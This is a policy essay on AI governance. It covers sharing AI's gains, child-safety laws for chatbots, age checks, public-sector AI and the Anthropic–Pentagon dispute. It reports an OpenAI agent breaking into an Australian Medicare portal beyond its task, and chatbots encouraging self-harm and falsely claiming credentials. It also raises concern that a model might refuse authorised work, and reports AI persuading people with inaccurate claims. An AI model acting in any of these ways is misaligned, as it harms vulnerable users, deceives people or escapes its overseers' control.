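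The meeting was a reasonable use of the officials' influence, but it depended on Anthropic's choice to discuss the model with the government and restrict its release. If a developer had done neither, the banks might have learned about the model from an attack. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called in November for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after release.

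### Who receives the gains

Safeguards on accounts protect people who already have money. Most working households live mainly on wages, and if machines did most of the work, much of that income would go to the machines' owners. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would share this money through taxes, public funds or individual ownership.

In an interview with Axios in May 2025, Dario Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue that companies earn from their models. If that revenue were $300 billion a year, the tax would raise $9 billion, or about $26 for each American. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. A 3% tax could raise that much only if AI revenue exceeded the output of the world economy, so these payments would require a far higher rate.

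The main objection to taxing AI revenue is that it raises the price of every use, including those that replace nobody, such as a translation tool that lets a doctor talk to more patients. A report by Bernie Sanders' Senate staff in October 2025 proposed a "robot tax" on large companies instead. That aims more directly at lost jobs, but tax officials would have to decide which losses a machine had caused, and a company that used AI agents from its first day would have no dismissals to count.

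A public fund would own shares in companies and pay the returns to citizens, much as Alaska has done with its oil money since 1982. Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas in October 2025, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. To give every American $1,000 a month, a fund paying out 4% a year would need about $100 trillion, more than all listed American companies were worth at the end of 2025. The fund could start with small payments and grow if AI companies grew.

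The government would have a conflict of interest because it would own part of an industry it regulates. Suppose the fund held 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion. If officials withdrew the developer's main model and its shares fell by 20%, the public would lose $20 billion. Independent managers and a broad mix of shares would reduce the pressure on officials, but citizens who relied on the dividend would still notice when it fell.

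Giving the shares to individuals avoids government ownership. The United States has a small scheme, created in July 2025, that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year above inflation, the deposit would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. That is too little to replace a salary, and the scheme gives nothing to a 50-year-old who loses her job next year.

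In 2025, Sam Altman suggested going further and giving everyone on Earth a share of the world's AI capacity to use, sell or pool with others. People who urgently needed cash would probably sell their shares cheaply, and ownership could become as concentrated as before. Issuing a new share each year, and not letting people sell future ones, would prevent that. Altman's is the only one of these proposals that would give anything to the girl in the Azerbaijani village whom Bostrom and colleagues had in mind. It is also the hardest to carry out, because her government has no power to tax or take shares in the companies that would have to provide the AI capacity.

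## Letting AI systems talk to, teach and look after children

An adult who lets an agent handle money can cap its payments, read the statement and switch providers. A nine-year-old talking to a chatbot can do almost none of the equivalent, so somebody else has to do it for her. She also can't accept the risk as an adult could. Children can usually back out of contracts because the law presumes they don't understand them, and the same applies when a child taps "I agree" under a chatbot's terms.

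Children are also worse than adults at noticing a machine's mistakes. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer and colleagues asked people which of several lines matched another in length, while small robots beside them gave wrong answers aloud. Adults ignored the robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% right alone but 75% with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Children who defer to robots on a task this simple will probably also defer to a fluent chatbot about events they have never heard of.

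Attachment is harder to measure. A young child may treat a talking bear as a friend, and she is more likely to do what a friend suggests. The effects may also appear long after the product is gone. If a toy sold in 2026 makes a four-year-old slower to make friends, her parents may not notice until she is nine, and by then it would be hard to prove that the toy was the cause.

Companion chatbots keep up a relationship with the user, often as a friend, partner or fictional character. Tutors explain schoolwork, toys put a chatbot inside a doll or a bear, and childcare machines would watch a child with no adult in the room. They need different evidence because a bad tutor wastes a school term, while a bad childcare machine could let a toddler drown. But the same general-purpose chatbot can be a tutor in the afternoon and a companion at night, so a rule that depends on how a company labels its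 product will miss many of these uses.

### Deaths that reached the courts

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the service lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Garcia later told Congress that a chatbot had acted as his romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*).

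The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. She did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. No court will now decide that, because in January 2026 the defendants settled this case and four similar ones in New York, Colorado and Texas on secret terms.

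Character.AI announced in autumn 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer (Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A family that sued it now would generally have to join the other creditors.

The cases against OpenAI are still open. KERA News' *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, which offered to help write his suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility and has blamed his "misuse" of the product, among other things (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). That defence is weaker when the user is a child than when the user is an adult, because a company that lets teenagers use its product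 should expect some of them to misuse it.

A San Francisco court is handling Raine's case together with 11 others (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Two of the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' motion involved minors. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI in the same city. They say he had used ChatGPT for homework and hiking routes for nearly three years before his conversations with it about philosophy turned dark. They allege that he asked it about ending his life at about two o'clock one morning, and that it never alerted them in the 23 days before his death (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). The families were still pursuing their claims in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

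KERA News reports that NPR found at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots, many involving children. That count doesn't measure how dangerous chatbots are, because nobody knows how many children were harmed but didn't sue, or how many a chatbot dissuaded from harming themselves. Suicide also tends to have several causes, and a chat log shows what the chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without it. Courts have to settle causation before they award damages, but a regulator doesn't need to wait for them, because a chatbot that offers to help a child write a suicide note has failed whether or not the child would have lived without it.

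### What is known about companions

Teenagers now commonly use chatbots. Duffy cites a December 2025 Pew Research Center study in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used them daily. Common Sense Media, an American charity that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. Roughly a third found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. That might mean the companions are good or the friendships are poor, and a one-time survey can't show which.

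A trial could test whether chatbots make children lonelier, but the best-known one used adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Four weeks is also too short to show how years of use would affect a child.

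The case for restricting AI companions for children therefore rests on a few terrible incidents, some worrying correlations and what psychologists know about children. This evidence is enough to justify limits on how a companion behaves, but it is weaker support for banning 17-year-olds from using any companion. A legislature could still reasonably decide that a 17-year-old loses little by waiting a year.

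### Tutors, with and without guidance

The evidence on tutoring is much better, because schools can randomise classes and set exams. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface. Others used a version that was given the solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told to offer hints instead of answers. A third group had only their books and notes. Afterwards everyone took an exam without help.

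| | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, and did not realise that they were learning less. A school that looked only at their practice scores would have judged the chatbot a success. The tutor that gave hints avoided this harm, but its pupils' better practice scores brought no clear benefit in the exam.

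Results elsewhere are more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria where pupils used a GPT-4 chatbot with a teacher in the room. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past roughly 12% of the others. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

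Google and the British company Eedi tested a newer model, LearnLM, on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, and published the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, either a human tutor helped by text message or LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them. Tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts with little or no change. Pupils who had LearnLM's help then solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils helped only by a human. The trial was small, and the companies that ran it had an interest in the result. Because human tutors supervised LearnLM, the trial is not evidence for leaving a child alone with an AI tutor.

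Models have become much more capable since these trials, which could make either effect larger. The GPT-4 chatbot in Turkey got only about half the problems right, so a careful pupil had some reason to check its working, but would have no such reason with a model that is always right. Such a model could also be a far better teacher if its developer trained it to withhold answers and the child couldn't get them from another chatbot.

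### Comparing the rules

California's first law on companion chatbots, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), gives special protections only to users the company knows are minors, so companies have a reason not to find out users' ages. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, removes that reason. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

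Under SB 1119, the default settings of a child's companion chatbot must prevent it from keeping a lasting memory of earlier conversations, sending push notifications, or running for more than an hour at a stretch or two hours a day. The memory rule is looser from age 16. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering the child excessively or encouraging her to hide her use from her parents.

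The table compares these laws with four other instruments. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, but the entries for China are based on the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025.

| | Age line | Prohibited conduct | In a crisis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Known minors | Sexual images, or telling a minor to have sex | Refer any user to a crisis service | Victims can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
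| California SB 1119 | Under 18 | Encouraging self-harm, romance, claims to be conscious, and more | Warn a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional, plus lawsuits |
| US GUARD Act (proposed) | Under 18 | Any AI companion for minors, and sexual conduct with them | Soliciting self-harm would be a crime | Up to $100,000 per offence in the House version |
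| China (draft) | Under 18 | Emotional companionship without a guardian's consent, and emotional manipulation | A person takes over the conversation and contacts the guardian | Warnings, then suspension of the service |
| UK Online Safety Act | Under 18 | Letting children see pornography or encouragement of suicide, on services the act covers | Regulator's codes tell some services to direct children to support | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is more |
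| Australian industry codes | Under 18 | Sexual, self-harm and eating-disorder material for minors | Block self-harm material | Up to A$49.5 million |

Britain's act covers a chatbot if it searches the web or lets users share its output with other users, which leaves out some companion chatbots that talk to one person at a time. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s does not generally apply to stand-alone chatbots, so Australia regulates them mainly through the industry codes.

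SB 1119's penalties multiply with the number of children affected. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company $500 million, or 500 times the maximum for a violation of California's law on frontier models. The audit requirement is weaker. From 2029 companies need an independent child safety audit every two years, but those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption partly addresses the complaint, recorded in the California State Assembly's *SB 1119*, that the bill would cost start-ups disproportionately, but it would almost certainly have applied to Character.AI too.

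The dates also leave a gap. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its duties start on 1 July. The section that deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors has no later start date, so for six months neither law appears to require a companion chatbot to remind a child to take a break. SB 243's duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service survives, and the legislature could close the rest of the gap with a one-line amendment.

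Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have kept children from companions that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence or having sexually explicit conversations, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Newsom wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", he wrote in his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*. The bill probably would have had that effect, because any language model can foreseeably misbehave occasionally. SB 1119's requirement of reasonable measures is easier to meet, but it leaves more to argue over in court.

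Newsom did accept SB 867, which for four years bans companies from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. A temporary ban makes sense for very young children, who can't tell a parent what a toy said to them. The ban will be much more useful if researchers study such toys under supervision while it lasts, because otherwise legislators will know no more in 2030 than they do now.

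The federal GUARD Act would go further than SB 1119 and ban AI companions for all minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Congress has until January 2027 to pass it. The fines in the table come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026). One problem is that the committee's text, published by GovInfo, defines a companion to include a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". An AI mathematics tutor that replied kindly to a pupil who said she was miserable might qualify, and its developer might then train it to change the subject.

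States are free to act in the meantime. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws proposes a federal law that would not override state protections for children. The exemption does not expressly limit the task force the order created to sue states, but a lawsuit against a child safety law would be hard to defend politically. A bigger risk is that state laws do very little. KERA News reports that technology companies have helped draft many of the bills, and that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

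### The age check

All these rules depend on knowing who is a child. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10% are minors, and its age check makes a mistake 5% of the time in each direction:

Minors the check misses: 10 million × 0.05 = 500,000

Adults it wrongly restricts: 90 million × 0.05 = 4.5 million

The check classes 14 million people as minors, and about a third of them are adults. The company could make it stricter, so that it missed only 1% of minors but restricted 15% of adults. That would protect another 400,000 minors and restrict another nine million adults.

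A check that estimates age from a face or a writing style will rarely mistake a ten-year-old for an adult, but it will often mistake a 17-year-old for an adult or a 19-year-old for a minor. Most of the minors it misses will therefore be older teenagers, who need the protection least, and most of the adults it wrongly restricts will be young.

Whether 4.5 million mistakes are tolerable depends on what happens to those adults. If they get a two-hour limit and a less flattering chatbot, most will manage. If they lose the service, many will want to appeal, usually by uploading an identity document. If 80% did so, the company or its contractor would hold 3.6 million documents. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers had taken photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Many of those users had appealed over their age. A company should delete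 such documents as soon as it has checked them.

California's laws offer a less intrusive way to check ages. From 2027 a phone's operating system will pass each app the user's age bracket, based on the age someone entered when setting up the device. The chatbot company learns that a user is 13 to 15, for instance, but not her name or face. The method fails when a family shares a tablet or a teenager sets up her own phone with a false birthday. The GUARD Act would not accept a typed birthday on its own, so companies would keep out more children but collect more documents.

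Congress has considered other bills on children's safety online that expressly avoid requiring age checks. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports the Congressional Research Service's warning that companies may adopt checks anyway to find out whom they have to protect. A better rule would require more accurate checks where more is at stake. Every user of uncertain age could get the milder protections without proving their age, and only those who wanted sexual or romantic conversations would have to show that they were adults.

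### When to tell a parent

Mathias Habib's mother says that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her. SB 1119 would not necessarily have required a warning, even for a child in California. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. The company can choose the helpline even if a parent's account is linked, and it will have little alternative if the parents never linked one, which busy parents often won't.

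Requiring an alert every time would also cause harm. Suppose that 10 million children use a chatbot and one in 1,000 is in imminent danger at some point in a month. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce:

True alerts: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

False alerts: 9,990,000 × 0.01 ≈ 99,900

About 92% of the alerts would go to parents whose child was not in danger. Most would be frightened for an evening, which is a small harm compared with the benefit of reaching 9,000 families in time. But some parents would punish the child, and some children are in distress because of their parents. A teenager who learns that the chatbot reports to her father may stop confiding in it and tell nobody else. SB 1119 addresses part of this problem by prohibiting alerts that risk serious harm to the child and requiring the company to tell the child that it is notifying a parent.

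China's draft put a person into the conversation, which seems the best of these responses if the person is trained and speaks the child's language. That person could dismiss most false alarms within minutes and ask the child whom she would like to call. At 20 minutes each, 108,900 alerts a month would take about 36,000 hours, or some 230 full-time staff, which a company with 10 million child users can afford.

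### Who should decide, and on what evidence

The law should prohibit some chatbot conduct with children even when a parent consents. Under SB 1119 a parent can lengthen a child's sessions or switch on the chatbot's memory, but can't allow it to simulate a romance with a 12-year-old. This division is right because parents know whether their own child uses a companion chatbot to practise for a difficult conversation or to avoid one, while the state knows how a product has affected thousands of children. Teenagers should get more privacy as they grow up, particularly when they ask about abuse, health or sexuality.

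Schools are better placed than parents to choose an AI tutor, because they can compare classes and test pupils without the tutor's help. Their choice also binds families who disagree. California's new laws let families refuse school-issued laptops, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), but a family that refuses needs an alternative that doesn't leave the child behind. Before a school hands a subject to an AI tutor, it should ask for a randomised trial comparing the tutor with ordinary teaching, with unaided exams at the end of the term and a year later. The Turkish trial showed that practice scores and pupils' opinions of how much they have learned are not enough.

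Researchers studying AI companions should start with volunteers aged 16 and 17 and follow them for at least two years. They should measure friendships, sleep and self-harm, and the companies should give the researchers the conversation logs with the teenagers' consent. A good result would justify relaxing the limits for that age group but not for ten-year-olds.

Childcare needs the most evidence, because one unnoticed accident can kill. By the rule of 3/n, showing that a machine allows fewer than one serious accident in a million hours would take three million accident-free hours. A thousand homes using the machine eight hours a day, with an adult always present, could reach that total in about a year. The result would apply only to similar families and that version of the machine. A parent could reasonably start by working in the next room, but should not leave the house until other families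 have done so safely for a long time with help minutes away.

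## Using AI systems in government, infrastructure and the armed forces

A public body that adopts an AI system decides for everyone it serves, including people who would have refused. A family can refuse an AI tutor, but it can't switch to another tax office, electricity grid or army. A public body may also have powers that companies lack, such as detaining people or stopping the benefits they live on.

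### Five decisions, in order

Before a public body delegates work to an AI system, it should decide which choices a person must make, who is responsible for the rest, what people will review, how someone can appeal, and how the service will run if the system goes offline. The order matters because later decisions depend on earlier ones. For example, an agency can't design an appeals process until it knows which official has the power to reverse a decision.

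| | Benefits office | Electricity grid | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that stay with a person | Ending someone's only income | Which districts lose power first in a shortage | Whether to use lethal force |
| Who answers for the rest | A named senior official | The head of the control room | The commander who gave the order |
| Human review | Before each decision against a claimant | Of the system's limits, in advance | Before each strike |
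| Appeal | To an official who can reverse the decision, while payments continue | A claim for compensation | An independent inquiry, with compensation for victims or their families |
| If the system goes offline | Staff handle urgent claims by hand | Engineers run the grid manually | Crews use methods they have practised without it |

A person should make any choice that could cause irreversible harm, use force against somebody or put one group's interests above another's. Software can calculate how much power a city needs, but choosing whether to black out a suburb or a factory is political, and voters should be able to remove whoever made that choice. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping applied this principle to nuclear weapons in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over their use.

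The official accountable for an AI system needs the authority to change or stop it, because otherwise they would take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

Some actions must happen too quickly for a person to review them first, as when a power station fails and the grid must rebalance within seconds. Engineers can instead approve a range of actions beforehand and enforce it with a simple device that the AI system can't alter, like the automatic limits that Knight Capital lacked.

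Planning for an outage mostly means keeping enough trained people. Suppose a benefits agency's AI system decides 10,000 claims a day, and an official would need 30 minutes to decide one from scratch. Replacing the system would take 625 full-time staff. If the agency had only 104, they could decide about 1,700 claims a day, and an outage of 18 days, as long as the one that hit users of Claude Fable 5, would leave about 150,000 people waiting. The agency could pay claimants provisionally and start with those who have no other income, but only if it had planned to. A 2024 audit found that Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, was poorly placed to keep its services running after a major cyber incident, according to TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?*

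### What human review catches

Human review means that a person checks an AI system's decision and has the power to change it. If officials spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 decisions, the agency would need:

10,000 × 5 minutes ÷ 480 minutes a day ≈ 104 full-time staff

If 2% of the 10,000 daily decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, 100 wrong decisions a day remain. If the reviewers also wrongly overturned 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they would add 98 errors. Hiring the 104 reviewers would then reduce the agency's daily errors only from 200 to 198.

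Reviewing fewer cases for longer can work better. Suppose software flags the 1,000 decisions each day that are most likely to be wrong, and these contain 60% of the errors. At 15 minutes each, 31 staff could review them. If they caught 80% of the errors in these cases, they would correct 96 and introduce about nine new ones, leaving 113 wrong decisions a day. The agency should still check a random sample of the rest, because the flagging software may fail on the same kinds of cases as the system it checks.

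Some tasks need much less review than this. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* describes tools that detect missing pages in uploaded documents and send scanned images to the right team. A mistake there delays a claim by a few days, and the claimant will usually notice.

People may catch fewer than half of the errors, because they tend to accept a machine's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a usually reliable automated aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to mention, while those without the aid missed 3%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though their other instruments contradicted it.

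More recent evidence from government is more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This doesn't show that they would catch errors in either. It suggests that the problem is that people defer to any adviser who is usually right, so a second official who sees the first one's conclusion may not help much.

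An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding cases with known errors to their queue. If they catch only 20 of every 50, the agency should redesign the review before it tells the public that a person checks every decision. It could test having reviewers read the file and reach a view before they see the machine's recommendation.

### Robodebt and the right to appeal

Between 2015 and 2019 an Australian scheme known as Robodebt sent people automated demands to repay benefits. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, spreading a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

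A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and honestly claim benefits in the second half. The scheme would average her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and so treat her as having earned A$13,000 while on benefits. She would then have to disprove the resulting debt, perhaps with payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Some appealed and won. The department did not challenge those rulings, which could have led to a public judgment on its method, and it kept using the method on everyone else. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

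An appeal can help the person who brings it without fixing the fault that caused the error. If 100 wrong decisions a day survive review and 5% of the people affected appeal, the agency learns of only five of them. When one appeal shows that a method is wrong, the agency should have to recheck every case in which it used that method. It should also have to prove a debt before collecting it, since it holds the records and the claimant often doesn't.

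### Europe's high-risk duties and California's firing rule

The EU's high-risk category covers many AI systems used in policing, critical infrastructure, public benefits, border control and the courts. Developers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, log what the systems do, and design them so that people can oversee and override them.

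A public body that uses such a system must itself assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, keep the logs for at least six months, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and in most cases register the use. Someone affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote facial recognition before anyone acts on it.

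The act names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the students in the flight experiment knew that their aid could be wrong.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The act as adopted also gave public authorities until 2030 to make older systems comply. The act has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025, and data protection law already restricts significant decisions made entirely by machines. Developers had a fair argument for delay because the technical standards were not ready. But a benefits office can assess how a system might affect claimants' rights without those standards, so governments could start doing that now. The act does not apply to military or national security uses.

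In 2026, California banned employers from firing people on the decision of an AI system alone. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated management the year before. The weak point of any such ban is that a person can satisfy it by doing very little. A manager could approve 200 dismissals in an hour, spending 18 seconds on each. An employer should have to show that the manager read the employee's side and could have decided otherwise.

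### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An AI system can also harm a public body that never chose to use it. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. At the Medicare portal, it read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

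Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took until 10 September to notify the government, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. The delay had several causes:

| Period | Length | Cause | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach | Closer monitoring of agents |
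| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first | A deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the warning then moved slowly through government | An emergency contact with staff on duty |

OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). With a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery, the warning would have come 26 days earlier, but still eight weeks after the breach.

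The 29 days matter most, because during them OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server that the government was unaware of. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that attackers now exploit a newly found weakness within about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies should have to report a weakness in someone else's system at once and explain later how they found it.

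OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and conceded that disclosure is currently at their discretion (ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes immediate reporting as mandatory under the plans, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation is only that the government "consider" it. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and wants a new regulator to enforce the rules. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government has also ordered a check of its own systems by March.

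The review also asked officials to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If the offence were based on a company's precautions, prosecutors would not have to prove what the software or its makers intended. British law already treats bribery this way, since a company is liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them. The review's proposal to protect those who promptly disclose incidents should become law at the same time, so that companies don't hide incidents.

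### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025. By September it wanted the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court filing that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

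Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*). The Pentagon replies that no private vendor should dictate how it lawfully uses a tool it has bought.

American policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but no statute bans autonomous weapons. Agencies can also buy data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine those records into a file on every citizen. A promise to stay within the law would therefore permit some of what Anthropic fears. But a commander can't plan an operation around a tool that might refuse halfway through, and Anthropic wasn't elected to decide how the government uses AI.

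On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department then issued notices under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the first ruling, and its *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes the second.

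| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the statute covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
| Result | Anthropic won four of its five claims | The department won 2–1 |
| Motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Procedure | Anthropic had no chance to respond | The department skipped required steps, but this made no difference |

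The appeals court did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The court found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop the model from doing authorised work.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

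The department was entitled to buy from someone else, and even the California ruling left it free to do so. A designation is a much more severe penalty, because it makes other companies choose between Anthropic and their military contracts. Anthropic objects in its petition that the appeals court's reading could apply to every government contractor. That worry is fair, since nearly all software has limits that its maker chose.

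Suppliers and defense secretaries should not decide how far machines may watch citizens or kill people. Congress could set those limits in law. It could also require suppliers to disclose built-in restrictions before a sale and give notice before changing them. Agreement on weapons may be closer than it appears from the lawsuits. In November, Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, which resembles one of the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop.

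### How well AI persuades people

A government or company that can change people's minds has less need to watch or threaten them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, first published their results in June.

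In the first three experiments, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the statements, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

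| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Debaters who then practised against the AI did slightly better but still lost. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants could rarely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

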